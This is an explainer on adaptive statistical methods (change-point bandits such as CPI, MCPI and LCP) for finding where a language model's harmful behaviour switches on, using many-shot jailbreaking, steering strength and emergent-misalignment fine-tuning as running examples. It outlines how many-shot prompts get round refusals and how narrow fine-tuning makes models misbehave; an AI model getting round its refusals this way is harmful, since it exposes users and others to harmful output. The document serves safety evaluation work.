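# Finding where a model's dangerous behaviour switches on: change-point bandits and adaptive evaluation

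## The problem of locating a switch in model behaviour

Change-point identification is the statistical problem of finding where a quantity jumps from one level to another. Evaluators of language models face this problem when they vary one setting and a behaviour appears partway through the range. A model might refuse a class of request, or fail at a dangerous task, at low settings and comply or succeed at high ones. The evaluator wants to locate the switch with few tests. Statisticians have written algorithms for such problems that use the results so far to choose where to test next.

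Many-shot jailbreaking is a convenient case. It gets round a model's refusals by filling the prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. A model may refuse a request when the prompt contains no examples but comply when it contains a hundred. An evaluator who tries every number of examples from 0 to 128 and collects 100 answers at each needs 12,900 answers. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the strongest public models, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). If each example is 200 tokens long and each answer 300, an answer costs about a cent with no examples and about 22 cents with 128. The whole sweep costs roughly $1,500, before the cost of scoring the answers. Caching the repeated part of the prompt, at $0.20 per million tokens, would remove most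 of that cost. Still, the sweep estimates each compliance rate only to within about ten percentage points, and most of the answers come from settings far from the switch.

### The axes and the price of a point

The axis is the one setting that the evaluator varies. Six axes are in common use, and testing one more point can take many millions of times more resources on one axis than on another.

An evaluator can set the number of prompt examples, the temperature and the steering strength when querying a finished model, so testing a new value requires only the queries made at that value. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, varied the number of examples up to 128, using yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token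 is. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that a model refuses when it always picks the most likely token, and tested whether the model still refuses them at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, with ten random seeds at each.

Steering means adding a multiple of a chosen vector to a model's internal activations, and the multiple is the strength. This requires access to those activations, which public interfaces to commercial models do not normally give. Strength also has a natural upper limit, because strong steering makes the output incoherent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) capped the strength at the level where 10% of outputs became incoherent.

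A query is cheap only if one answer is enough to score. Tests of dangerous capabilities often require the model to work through a long task, which makes each attempt expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, a little under $2 each. In the PaperBench benchmark, one attempt at reproducing a machine-learning paper with OpenAI's older o1 model cost about $400 in model fees.

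Searching along the remaining axes requires training a model. The fine-tuning step is the least demanding of these axes, since a single run passes through every step and the trainer can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They saved a checkpoint every five steps of a run of about 40, and scored 720 outputs per model, three for each of 240 prompts. One such run provides about eight points at which to measure behaviour. If the switch occurs between steps 10 and 15, locating it more precisely requires training the model again and saving more checkpoints.

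Testing how the share of harmful data in the fine-tuning set affects a model's behaviour requires a separate fine-tune for each share. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and trained a separate model on each mixture of correct and incorrect examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used recipe datasets in which poisonous fish dishes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) framed the problem as a search for the threshold of bad data that a fine-tuned model can tolerate.

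Scale, measured in parameters or training compute, is the most expensive axis, so evaluators usually work with existing models. Schreiber and Goldstein compared 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. The Pythia collection, built for research on training, has 16 models in eight sizes with 154 checkpoints each, which gives 2,464 ready-made points on the axes of size and training step. Where no model exists, refining an estimate of where a behaviour switches on requires a whole training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts compute into money by dividing the number of arithmetic operations by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. If a chip runs at a quarter of the paper's figure for peak speed and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $2.2 million. Denain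 and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models.

### Samples, response curves and change points

A sample is one scored model output at one point on the axis. In the simplest scheme, it is 1 if the model complied and 0 if it refused. The response curve gives the true rate of the behaviour at each point, which is the share of ones that unlimited sampling there would produce. One sample is weak evidence about that rate. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful requests on four models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and found requests that a model refused under one combination and complied with under another. Bigelow and colleagues avoided some of this sampling noise by reading the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" directly, which is possible when the answer is one word and the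 experimenter can see the probabilities.

In practice an evaluator tests a finite grid of K points. The literature calls each of them an arm, for a reason that comes below. If arm i has true rate μᵢ, a sample from it is

y = μᵢ + ε,

where ε is noise with an average of zero. At an arm with a compliance rate of 30%, the noise is +0.7 when the model complies and −0.3 when it refuses. The noise variance, written σ², is the average squared size of ε. For scores of 0 and 1 it equals μᵢ(1 − μᵢ), which is never more than 1/4 and falls towards zero where the model nearly always refuses or nearly always complies.

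Lazzaro and Pike-Burke (2025), in *Fixed-Confidence Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback*, assume that the noise follows a Gaussian bell curve with a known variance. Refusal scores plainly do not. Graf and Thuot (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback*, ask for less, namely that the noise be sub-Gaussian. For every number λ it must satisfy

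E[exp(λε)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2),

where E denotes the average. The condition keeps large errors about as rare as they would be under a Gaussian. Any score that lies between 0 and 1 meets it with σ = 1/2, so it covers refusals, pass marks and graded scores alike. Both papers also require each sample's noise to be independent of every other's, which is a stronger demand than it looks when the same few prompts come round again and again.

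The theory also assumes that the response curve is piecewise constant, meaning that it consists of flat stretches separated by jumps. Each jump is a change point, and its size Δ is the difference between the rates on either side. If the compliance rate is 2% for up to 40 examples and 85% from 41 onwards, the curve has one change point, between 40 and 41, with Δ = 0.83. A grid of K arms has K − 1 gaps where a change point could lie. Graf and Thuot use no grid. Their evaluator may query any point between 0 and 1 and aims to locate the change point to within a distance η, which corresponds to a grid of about 1/η arms. This suits temperature better than the number of examples, which is always a whole number. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) takes a related idea from physics, a sudden shift in behaviour as a control parameter varies, but only experiments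 can show whether real response curves have flat stretches.

Most work on change points concerns time. A sensor on a machine gives one reading a second, and the statistician wants to know when its average shifted, either from the finished record or as soon as possible while the machine runs. The statistician cannot repeat a past reading. When the change point lies on an axis such as the number of examples, the curve stays fixed, and the evaluator can test again at 40 examples as often as the budget allows. Graf and Thuot call these change points spatial. Fine-tuning step can belong to either type of problem. Watching a live run for the first sign of misalignment is a problem about time, while sampling repeatedly from the saved checkpoints of a finished run is a problem about an axis. A spatial problem can also come to involve time if a provider updates the model halfway through an evaluation,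 because the rates at the arms then change while the evaluator is sampling. The theory of spatial change points assumes that these rates stay fixed.

### Fixed confidence, fixed budget and Track-and-Stop

Because measurements are noisy, any finite search can end with the wrong answer. In the fixed-confidence setting, the evaluator chooses an acceptable error probability δ, say 5%, and samples until the procedure can guarantee that it names the wrong place with probability at most δ. The number of samples depends on chance as well as on the difficulty of the problem, and a good procedure keeps the average low. In the fixed-budget setting, the evaluator sets the number of samples beforehand and makes the error probability as small as that number permits. *Fixed-Budget Change Point Identification in Piecewise Constant Bandits* (Lazzaro and Pike-Burke, 2025) studies the fixed-budget setting for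 a curve with one change point. A laboratory that must defend a safety claim has reason to prefer fixed confidence, while an outside group with a $5,000 grant may have to use a fixed budget.

In a bandit problem, a person repeatedly chooses among several sources of random payoffs and sees only the payoff from the source just chosen. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, so each source is called an arm. Research on these problems began in the 1930s with clinical trials in mind, and much of it is about collecting as much reward as possible while choosing. In best-arm identification, the experimenter wants only to find the arm with the highest average payoff, however many poor payoffs turn up during the search. An evaluator is in the same position, because a refusal and a compliance are equally useful as data.

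Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) introduced Track-and-Stop for this problem in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*. They first asked how an experimenter who already knew each arm's true average would divide samples among the arms to prove to someone else which arm is best. The division depends on which wrong answers are easiest to confuse with the right one. For three arms with success rates of 50%, 10% and 2%, they calculated that the best division gives about 39% of the samples to the first arm, 42% to the second and 19% to the third.

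In practice the experimenter does not know the averages, so Track-and-Stop estimates them from the samples so far. It calculates the best division of samples among the arms as if the estimates were true, then samples an arm that has received less than its share. It repeats the calculation as new samples arrive. It stops once the evidence against every rival answer passes a threshold that depends on δ, and reports the answer best supported by its estimates.

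This loop can go wrong early if a few unlucky samples make the best arm look poor, because the method then neglects that arm and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Garivier and Kaufmann address this with forced exploration, which keeps sampling every arm occasionally whatever the current estimates are. Lazzaro and Pike-Burke keep the whole scheme but look for neighbouring arms with a jump between them instead of the arm with the highest average, and they change the sampling and stopping formulas to match.

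Forced exploration is harmless on an axis such as temperature, where an evaluator can sample any arm by querying the same model. It is poorly suited to axes that require training. To sample every arm on a grid of harmful-data shares, an evaluator has to fine-tune a model for each share, which uses up most of the budget. The theory minimises the number of samples, so the first output from a new model counts the same as the hundredth from an old one, even though getting the first means paying for fine-tuning.

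### Three questions about a switch

"Where does the behaviour switch on?" can mean at least three things, with possibly different answers. For example, a model might comply with 1% of requests when the prompt holds up to 30 examples, 8% when it holds 31 to 90, and 80% when it holds more than 90.

An evaluator who wants to understand the model will probably ask for the largest jump, which lies between 90 and 91. Change-point algorithms are the closest match to this question, though a loose one. When the number of jumps is unknown, Lazzaro and Pike-Burke, as well as Graf and Thuot, count any true change point as correct, so a search for one jump would succeed if it returned 30.

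An evaluator who has to set a limit on prompt length needs the crossing point, where the rate first passes a tolerance chosen in advance. With a tolerance of 5%, it lies between 30 and 31. Reporting 90 would overstate the acceptable range threefold. A curve can have a crossing point without a jump if it climbs smoothly. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) looks for a similar point in steering, with refusal as the behaviour that increases. It tests nine steering strengths from 0 to 20, on 100 prompts each, to find the strength at which the refusal rate has shifted by ten percentage points. This margin was chosen to exceed the three or four points by which rewording the prompts moved the rate in pilot runs.

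A model may also have no switch. *Look Before You Steer* allows for this by recording a vector that never produces the ten-point shift as "right-censored", which means that its threshold, if it has one, lies beyond the largest strength tested. The change-point guarantees don't cover this case, because Graf and Thuot's definition of a correct algorithm applies only to curves with at least as many jumps as the evaluator asks for. On a flat curve, an algorithm may keep sampling or name a place where nothing happens and still meet the definition. An evaluator who wants to certify that a model has no switch therefore needs a different test, and has to state how large a jump it would detect and over what range, because no number of samples can rule out an arbitrarily small jump or one past the end of the grid.

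## The minimum cost of certifying a jump

An evaluator who suspects that a model starts to comply between 40 and 41 examples still has to collect enough answers to rule out other locations for the jump. Lazzaro and Pike-Burke derived the minimum number of samples this takes for a curve with one jump. They also gave an algorithm, CPI, whose sample count approaches that minimum as the permitted error probability δ shrinks, and extended both results to curves with several jumps.

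Their model assumes flat stretches, Gaussian noise of known variance, and at least two arms in every stretch between two jumps. In the simplest case, the evaluator also knows that the curve has exactly one change point. The last arm before the jump is x\*, and the first arm after it is x\* + 1. An algorithm counts as correct if, on every curve of this kind, it stops after finitely many samples and names x\* with probability at least 1 − δ. Requiring this on every curve rules out an algorithm that always answers "40" without sampling, which would be right only when x\* = 40.

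### The closest rival curve

The lower bound comes from comparing the true curve, whose change point is x\*, with a rival curve whose change point is elsewhere. A correct algorithm outputs x\* with probability at least 1 − δ on the true curve and at most δ on the rival, so its samples must be sufficient to distinguish the two curves.

Statisticians measure how well a sample separates two curves by the logarithm of a ratio, namely how many times more probable the sample is under the true curve than under the rival. With Gaussian noise, a sample from arm i contributes (μᵢ − μ′ᵢ)²/(2σ²) of this evidence on average, where μᵢ is the true rate and μ′ᵢ the rival's. If Tᵢ is the number of samples that the algorithm takes at arm i, then every rival curve must satisfy

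Σᵢ E[Tᵢ] (μᵢ − μ′ᵢ)²/(2σ²) ≥ log(1/(4δ)),

with natural logarithms throughout. For δ = 5% the right-hand side is about 1.61.

The hardest rival to exclude is the one that the samples separate least from the truth. Suppose that its change point lies one arm further right. Arm x\* + 1 then has to share a level with the whole left-hand stretch, but the rival's level there can be anything. The least conspicuous choice is a compromise, the average of the two true levels weighted by the number of samples behind each. If the evaluator has taken A samples on the left-hand stretch and B at arm x\* + 1, the total evidence against this rival is

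Δ²AB/(2σ²(A + B)).

Moving the change point further right adds arms to B, which only increases the evidence. The closest alternatives are therefore the two curves whose jump is one arm to the right or one arm to the left.

The evaluator wants a division of samples that makes the weaker of these two cases as strong as possible. A sample at x\* counts against both rivals, whereas a sample further left counts only against the one that moves the jump right. The same holds in mirror image on the other side. Samples away from the jump are therefore wasted, and by symmetry the best division puts half of them on each neighbour of the jump. The compromise level then lies halfway between the two true levels, at a distance of Δ/2 from each. Every sample contributes (Δ/2)²/(2σ²) = Δ²/(8σ²) of evidence, and dividing the required evidence by this amount gives the minimum:

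E[number of samples] ≥ (8σ²/Δ²) log(1/(4δ)).

The bound does not depend on the size of the grid, and it quadruples when the jump is halved. If answers are scored 0 or 1, σ is at most 1/2. With σ = 1/2 and δ = 5%, the bound is about 80 answers for a jump of 20 percentage points, 320 for a jump of 10 points and 1,300 for a jump of 5. Garivier and Kaufmann use a sharper term in place of log(1/(4δ)), which raises these figures by about 65% at δ = 5%.

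For the jump from 2% to 85% in the earlier example, the bound is fewer than five answers. No algorithm could match that on a grid with 128 gaps, because five yes-or-no answers have only 32 possible patterns. The bound is realistic for an evaluator who already knows roughly where the jump is, because it leaves out the answers needed to find that rough location.

### How CPI samples and stops

CPI puts the half-and-half division into practice without knowing x\*. It works as follows, with t standing for the number of samples so far.

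1. Sample every arm once.
2. Average the samples at each arm, and take the largest difference between neighbouring averages as the estimated jump.
3. If any arm has fewer than √t samples, sample the arm that has the fewest.
4. Otherwise, sample whichever of the two arms beside the estimated jump has fewer samples.
5. Return to step 2 unless the evidence for the estimated jump has reached a threshold β(t, δ). If it has, stop and report that jump.

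Track-and-Stop algorithms usually solve an optimisation problem numerically before each sample. CPI needs only averages and counts, because Lazzaro and Pike-Burke solved the problem analytically.

The evidence in step 5 comes from the same formula as the lower bound, with observed averages in place of true rates. If the two arms beside the estimated jump have Tₐ and T_b samples and their averages differ by d, the statistic is

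Z(t) = TₐT_b d²/(2σ²(Tₐ + T_b)).

Z is half the square of the difference between two averages, measured in standard errors of that difference. Suppose the model complies with 1 of 50 requests at 40 examples and 41 of 50 at 41 examples. With σ = 1/2, the difference of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.1, so it is eight standard errors and Z is 8²/2 = 32.

That isn't enough for CPI to stop. The threshold is

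β(t, δ) = log(γt(K − 1)/δ) + 8 log log(γt(K − 1)/δ),

where γ is a constant of about 19 million. With 129 arms, 1,000 samples so far and δ = 5%, the threshold is 59, which corresponds to almost 11 standard errors. An ordinary test of a single comparison at the 5% level needs about two. Some of the difference is unavoidable, since CPI checks its evidence after every sample and could be fooled at any of 128 gaps. Much of it comes from cautious steps in the proof. For best-arm identification with scores of 0 and 1, Garivier and Kaufmann proved that a threshold of log(2t(K − 1)/δ) suffices, which is about 15 for the same numbers. In simulations they found that an even lower one, log((log t + 1)/δ), was still overcautious. It comes to about 5. Best-arm identification is a different problem, so CPI would need a new proof before an evaluator could borrow either threshold and keep the guarantee.

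The proof that CPI errs with probability at most δ does not use steps 3 and 4, so the guarantee holds however the evaluator chooses which arms to sample. CPI can return a false jump only if the averages at some pair of neighbouring arms are far from their true rates, and the threshold keeps the total probability of this, over all pairs and all times, to at most δ. On axes where each new arm requires a fine-tune, an evaluator could therefore skip the forced exploration in step 3, test only the models already available and stop by the same rule, with the same protection against returning a false jump. However, the search may then get stuck in the wrong place and never stop.

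The same reasoning covers a completely flat curve, a case that Lazzaro and Pike-Burke's theorem leaves out. Any stop on such a curve is a false alarm, so their proof implies that CPI stops with probability at most δ and otherwise samples forever. An evaluator who isn't sure that a switch exists can therefore trust a jump that CPI reports, but needs a separate limit on the number of samples.

### What asymptotic optimality promises

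Lazzaro and Pike-Burke prove that CPI is asymptotically optimal. As δ goes to zero, its expected number of samples divided by log(1/δ) approaches 8σ²/Δ², and the lower bound shows that no correct algorithm can achieve a smaller limit. CPI reaches this limit because forced exploration eventually makes the estimated jump correct and keeps it correct, while using only about K√t of the first t samples, a share that shrinks as t grows. Once the estimate is correct, nearly all samples go to the two arms on either side of the jump.

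The limit leaves out any part of the sample count that does not grow as δ shrinks. An algorithm that wasted a million samples at the start and then sampled optimally would still be asymptotically optimal, because a million divided by log(1/δ) goes to zero. The finite bound for CPI includes such fixed terms, which depend only on the curve and the size of the grid, alongside a term that grows with log(1/δ).

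Those other terms can be very large. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop*, gave the first finite bounds for Track-and-Stop in general. Their bound on the expected number of samples is

2eK + 10K⁴ + T₀(δ),

where e is about 2.72 and T₀(δ) is the part that grows as δ shrinks. For 129 arms, 10K⁴ is about 2.8 billion. Poiani and colleagues regard this term as a by-product of the proof, and they point to several benchmark studies in which Track-and-Stop used few samples at moderate values of δ. The theory thus permits a terrible start without predicting one.

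CPI starts slowly, however, because K arms cannot all have √t samples until t reaches K². On a grid of 129 arms, forced exploration therefore uses every sample up to about the 16,600th, which is more than the 12,900 answers in the full sweep described earlier. CPI samples the arms evenly during this phase, though it can stop sooner if its evidence is strong enough.

The theorem also relies on the threshold β(t, δ) becoming almost equal to log(1/δ), which happens only slowly as δ shrinks. At δ = 5% and the other values used above, the threshold is about 20 times log(1/δ). With t held at 1,000, it falls to twice log(1/δ) only when δ is around 10⁻²⁸. Nobody evaluating a language model needs an error probability that small, and doubts about the scoring or the choice of prompts would far outweigh it anyway. The minimum of 8σ²/Δ² is best read as a measure of how many more samples extra confidence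 requires once the search has settled, and an evaluation budget should allow for many more samples than this minimum suggests.

### The saving over an even sweep

Best-arm identification on a similar grid takes far more samples than locating a jump. Lazzaro and Pike-Burke compare the two problems on a curve where the first K − 1 arms share one level and the last arm is higher by Δ. Proving that the last arm is the best takes on the order of K(σ²/Δ²) log(1/δ) samples, because any other arm might be better, so each must be checked. Locating the jump takes on the order of (σ²/Δ²) log(1/δ) samples, without the factor K. When the curve has only one jump, all arms on the same side of it share the same level, so the evaluator need not check them separately.

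An even sweep loses this advantage. Lazzaro and Pike-Burke don't state how many samples it needs, but their formulas are enough to calculate the number. Suppose the evaluator spreads t samples equally over all K arms and stops when the evidence is sufficient. The evaluator can analyse the results in two ways.

If the evaluator knows that the curve has a single jump, the arms on each side can be pooled. In the formula for the rival that moves the jump right, A is then the number of samples on the whole left-hand stretch, and B is the t/K samples at arm x\* + 1. When A is much larger than B, AB/(A + B) is close to B, so the evidence is about tΔ²/(2Kσ²). Uniform sampling therefore needs about 2K(σ²/Δ²) log(1/δ) samples, which is about K/4 times the minimum of 8(σ²/Δ²) log(1/δ) that focused sampling needs. The factor is larger if the jump is near an end of the grid, because one of the pools is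 then small. With q arms on the shorter side, it is exactly (K/4)(q + 1)/q.

If the curve may have other jumps, pooling could average over different levels, so the evaluator has to compare neighbouring arms, with t/K samples at each. The evidence for the jump is then tΔ²/(4Kσ²). The number of samples needed doubles, and focused sampling reduces it by a factor of K/2.

To make the formulas easier to judge, the last column of this table gives the number of extra samples needed to cut the error probability δ tenfold, for a 20-point jump in the middle of a grid of 129 arms with σ = 1/2.

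| Sampling | Limiting cost per unit of log(1/δ) | Extra samples to cut δ tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Half on each side of the jump | 8σ²/Δ² | 115 |
| Even, with flat stretches pooled | about 2Kσ²/Δ² | 3,800 |
| Even, with neighbours compared | 4Kσ²/Δ² | 7,400 |

On such a grid the savings are about 33-fold and 65-fold, but they are much smaller on a short grid. The emergent-misalignment run described earlier had about eight saved checkpoints. If the jump were in the middle of these, focused sampling would save only a factor of 2.5 over a pooled sweep, even in the limit.

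The saving in money depends on where the jump lies, because long prompts cost more. At the uncached prices quoted earlier, an average answer in the many-shot sweep costs about 11 cents. An answer to a prompt with about 10 examples costs 3 cents, and one to a prompt with about 120 costs 20 cents. A pooled sweep would cost about 140 times as much as focused sampling if the jump lay between 10 and 11 examples, but only 20 times as much if it lay between 120 and 121. The sweep also estimates the compliance rate at every setting, which focused sampling doesn't.

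### Several jumps

With several jumps, the evaluator has to certify each one. Suppose first that the number of jumps is unknown and the evaluator wants N of them. A rival curve can now erase a jump by giving its two neighbouring arms a common level, since the extra steps that this creates on either side are allowed. The evidence against erasing jump j is Δⱼ²/(8σ²) for each sample taken beside it, exactly as in the case of one jump. Each jump therefore needs samples in proportion to 1/Δⱼ², divided equally between its two sides. If the curve has exactly N jumps, the total is at least

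8σ² log(1/(4δ)) × (1/Δ₁² + … + 1/Δ_N²).

Small jumps account for most of this sum. In the earlier example, with jumps of 0.07 after 30 examples and 0.72 after 90, the best division assigns 99% of the samples to the smaller jump. With σ = 1/2 and δ = 5%, the bound is about 660 answers for both jumps and about 6 for the larger jump alone.

Part of this contrast comes from using a single value of σ. Scores of 0 and 1 are much less noisy when the model nearly always refuses. Garivier and Kaufmann give a formula for comparing two arms with such scores, and the argument about erasing a jump leads to the same formula. It reduces the bound for the smaller jump, which is the one that matters to an evaluator with a tolerance of 5%, from about 657 answers to 98, with 57% of them at 30 examples and the rest at 31. The bound for the larger jump hardly changes, and the bound for the smaller jump is still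 about 18 times as large.

Lazzaro and Pike-Burke's algorithm for several jumps, MCPI, runs the CPI loop N times. After certifying a jump, it removes that gap from the list of candidates and keeps all its earlier data. Each round uses an error probability of δ/N, so the total stays below δ. MCPI tends to find large jumps first because its estimate is always the largest remaining difference. Lazzaro and Pike-Burke also considered dividing samples among all the jumps at once according to 1/Δ². They suspect this would be equally good in the limit, but it would certify all the jumps at about the same time. With MCPI, an evaluator could report a large switch early and then decide whether smaller ones are worth more samples.

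Jumps of equal size cause a difficulty when the evaluator needs to certify only one of them. *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers* (Degenne and Koolen, 2019) studies the general problem. In its simplest example, two arms both have averages below zero and the task is to name one such arm. If the averages are equal, the best plan is to put every sample on one arm, and either will do. Ordinary Track-and-Stop can keep switching between the two as its estimates fluctuate, which splits the samples between them. The paper fixes this by ranking the possible answers in advance and working on the highest-ranked one that the data still support. Switching between two equal jumps would likewise double the number of samples needed to certify either.

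MCPI has its own safeguard, which changes the estimated jump only if one observed difference exceeds another by a margin. But any two differences can satisfy the rule as printed, including those at a jump and at a flat spot, so the estimate could still switch between equal jumps. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare the new leader with the current estimate. The margin is also infinite until t exceeds K⁴, which is about 277 million samples on a grid of 129 arms. Lazzaro and Pike-Burke let the evaluator omit the check where no two jumps have the same size, and on a large grid the evaluator has little choice but to omit it. Graf and Thuot found that a K⁴ term also appears to be hidden in MCPI's finite bound, although it drops out as δ goes to zero.

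In that limit, MCPI needs 8σ² log(1/δ) times the sum of 1/Δ² over the N largest jumps in samples, which matches the lower bound when the curve may have more than N jumps. At ordinary values of δ, that lower bound can be negative and therefore uninformative, because Lazzaro and Pike-Burke's formula subtracts a term that sums 1/Δ² over every jump on the curve, including those the evaluator doesn't need. In the example above, the bound for finding one of the two jumps is negative at δ = 5%.

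Knowing the exact number of jumps helps surprisingly little. It rules out rivals that remove a jump and create new ones, leaving those that move a jump. Lazzaro and Pike-Burke's lower bound for this case uses rivals in which one arm next to a jump takes the level from the other side. Such a rival differs from the truth by Δ at one arm, rather than by Δ/2 at two, which gives a bound of 4σ² log(1/(4δ)) times the sum of 1/Δ². MCPI therefore needs at most twice the minimum number of samples in the limit, even though it doesn't use the number of jumps.

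With one jump the knowledge saves no samples, because the minimum is 8σ²/Δ² per unit of log(1/δ) with or without it. The same calculation shows no saving for two jumps separated by a reasonably long stretch. Each jump has an outer stretch whose level a rival can shift, and the only samples there that can rule the rival out are those beside that jump. The knowledge can save samples only when there are three or more jumps, because a middle jump then lies between two stretches that the evaluator is also sampling elsewhere.

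Asking for too many jumps is a more serious problem than not knowing the number. If the evaluator requests two jumps and the curve has one, MCPI will probably find that one and then search indefinitely for a second. Lazzaro and Pike-Burke suggest that people who can't choose N in advance could instead look for every jump larger than some size ε. They expect MCPI could be extended to this task, but leave that to future work.

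## The cost of searching before the jump is found

The minimum of 8σ²/Δ² samples per unit of log(1/δ) does not include the samples needed to find the neighbourhood of the jump. At δ = 5%, log(1/δ) is only about 3, so the search can easily take more samples than the certification.

Other bandit problems have the same gap. *Nearly Optimal Sampling Algorithms for Combinatorial Pure Exploration* (2017) points out that Garivier and Kaufmann treated the part of the sample count that does not depend on δ as a constant. This constant can be large compared with the rest even at δ = 1%. *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2020) proves a lower bound for finding every arm whose average is within ε of the best. One term in the bound becomes negligible as δ goes to zero but can account for most of the samples at δ = 5%. The proof averages over orderings of the arms, because an algorithm may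 happen to look in the right place first under one ordering but not on average over all of them. *On the complexity of All ε-Best Arms Identification* (2022) also averages over orderings to prove a separate lower bound for moderate values of δ.

### Detection and localisation

Graf and Thuot worked out the missing cost for change points. They divide the search into detection, which finds an interval around each jump, and localisation, which narrows the interval to the required precision η. The cost of detection depends on how close together the jumps are. For each jump, let s be the distance to the nearest other jump, as a fraction of the axis. If the curve has only one jump, s is 1 wherever the jump lies. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected number of samples for their algorithm, LCP, is at most

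σ² max 1/(sΔ²) + σ² (1/Δ₁² + … + 1/Δ_N²) log(1/(δη)).

The first term is the detection cost, a maximum over every jump on the curve. The second is the localisation cost, a sum over the N largest jumps.

Detecting a jump takes roughly as many samples as an even scan. Suppose a model refuses at both ends of the axis and complies only in a band of width s. About 2/s test points, spaced s/2 apart, are enough to guarantee that one falls inside the band. Each point needs on the order of σ²/Δ² samples to distinguish a difference of Δ from the noise, so the total is on the order of σ²/(sΔ²). The formula contains a maximum instead of a sum because a scan with enough samples to detect the hardest jump will also detect the others.

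Graf and Thuot call sΔ² the energy of a jump. A band that covers 1/32 of the axis and raises the compliance rate by 80 percentage points has the same energy as one that covers half the axis and raises it by 20 points. The two should be about equally hard to detect.

If a band on the many-shot axis, which has 128 gaps, contains just two arms, then s = 1/64 and the detection term is 64σ²/Δ². For δ = 5% and η = 1/256, which is precise enough to identify the right gap, the localisation term is about 17σ²/Δ². The two terms become equal only when δ falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹². These figures leave out constants, so the comparison is rough. The limit that Lazzaro and Pike-Burke proved for MCPI depends only on jump sizes, so it would be the same if the band covered half the axis.

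The detection term does not contain δ because the formula gives an average budget. A moderate scan usually finds the band, and later steps provide the required confidence. But a scan can miss the band by chance and have to be repeated. To get a budget that suffices with probability 1 − δ, Graf and Thuot multiply the detection term by log(1/δ) as well.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the scan

Graf and Thuot also prove a lower bound that matches this cost up to logarithmic factors. They consider an otherwise flat curve with a raised stretch of width s and height Δ, which could be in any of about 1/s non-overlapping places. If an algorithm takes T samples on the flat curve, at least one of these places receives no more than sT of them on average. Each sample there provides Δ²/(2σ²) of evidence, so the total is at most sTΔ²/(2σ²). This total has to reach about log(1/δ), so T must be on the order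 of (σ²/(sΔ²)) log(1/δ). Choosing test points adaptively doesn't help, because samples outside the raised stretch contain no information about where it is.

A similar count gives the number of evaluations needed to localise the jump. The jump could be at any of about s/η distinguishable positions within its surroundings, and telling them apart adds a term proportional to (σ²/Δ²) log(s/η).

An algorithm can still be fast on one curve, for example by always testing 60 examples first. The theorem is therefore that for any curve there is another of similar difficulty on which the algorithm needs this many samples with probability at least δ. The corresponding bound on the average number of samples has no log(1/δ) in its detection term, which is consistent with the cost of LCP.

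The lower bound applies only when the evaluator wants to find every jump on the curve. If the evaluator wants only some of them, the minimum number of samples is an open question, and the formula for LCP may greatly overestimate it. Graf and Thuot give the example of two jumps of size 1 at positions 1/4 and 3/4, each with a tiny jump of size ε at a distance ε from it. With ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, the tiny jumps raise the detection term to 8,000. An evaluator who wants only the two large jumps should not need these extra samples, because a coarse scan is enough to find them.

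### How LCP searches

LCP works in stages. In each stage, it divides its budget equally among four steps.

1. **Detection.** Divide the axis into 2 equal intervals, then 4, then 8 and so on, with the same number of samples for each level of division. Flag an interval if the averages at its two endpoints differ by more than a threshold. If one flagged interval lies inside another, keep the smaller one.
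2. **Jump estimation.** Sample the endpoints of the flagged intervals again to estimate the size of each jump, and keep the N intervals with the largest estimates.
3. **Halving.** Narrow down each interval by repeated halving. An interval with an estimated jump of size Δ receives samples in proportion to 1/Δ².
4. **Verification.** Take fresh samples at a distance η on either side of each candidate, and test whether the two averages differ.

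If all N candidates pass, LCP reports them and stops. Otherwise, it doubles the budget and starts a new stage.

The first step uses several levels of division because the spacing between jumps is unknown. A coarse level has few endpoints, so each receives enough samples to reveal small jumps that are far apart. Finer levels give each endpoint fewer samples but place the endpoints close enough together to catch a narrow band if its jumps are large.

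Verification is necessary because a flagged interval may contain many small jumps that add up to a large difference between its ends, in which case halving may settle on a place with no jump.

As with CPI, verification alone protects against false reports, so an evaluator could replace the first three steps with a guess based on an earlier model and risk only wasted samples. In the example from the first section, where compliance jumps from 2% to 85%, Graf and Thuot's analysis implies that a single test at δ = 5% needs at most 86 answers, 43 on each side. LCP needs more because it has to divide δ among all its candidates and stages.

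The theorem is no use for setting a budget, because the proof multiplies the detection term by a constant of about 740,000. Graf and Thuot conclude from their simulations that such large constants are a by-product of the proof.

### Halving with backtracking

LCP takes its halving step from Lazzaro and Pike-Burke's work on fixed budgets, which assumes that the curve has exactly one jump. The simpler of their two basic methods, plain halving, samples the left end, midpoint and right end of the current interval in each phase. If the midpoint's average differs more from the right end's than from the left end's, the search continues in the right half. Otherwise, it continues in the left. The evaluator doesn't need to know the rate on either side of the jump in advance.

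Suppose the jump lies between 40 and 41 examples. The search first compares 0, 64 and 128 examples, and keeps the interval from 0 to 64. It then tests 32 and keeps the interval from 32 to 64. After seven phases, only one of the 128 gaps is left. No method can guarantee the right gap with fewer than seven samples, even without noise.

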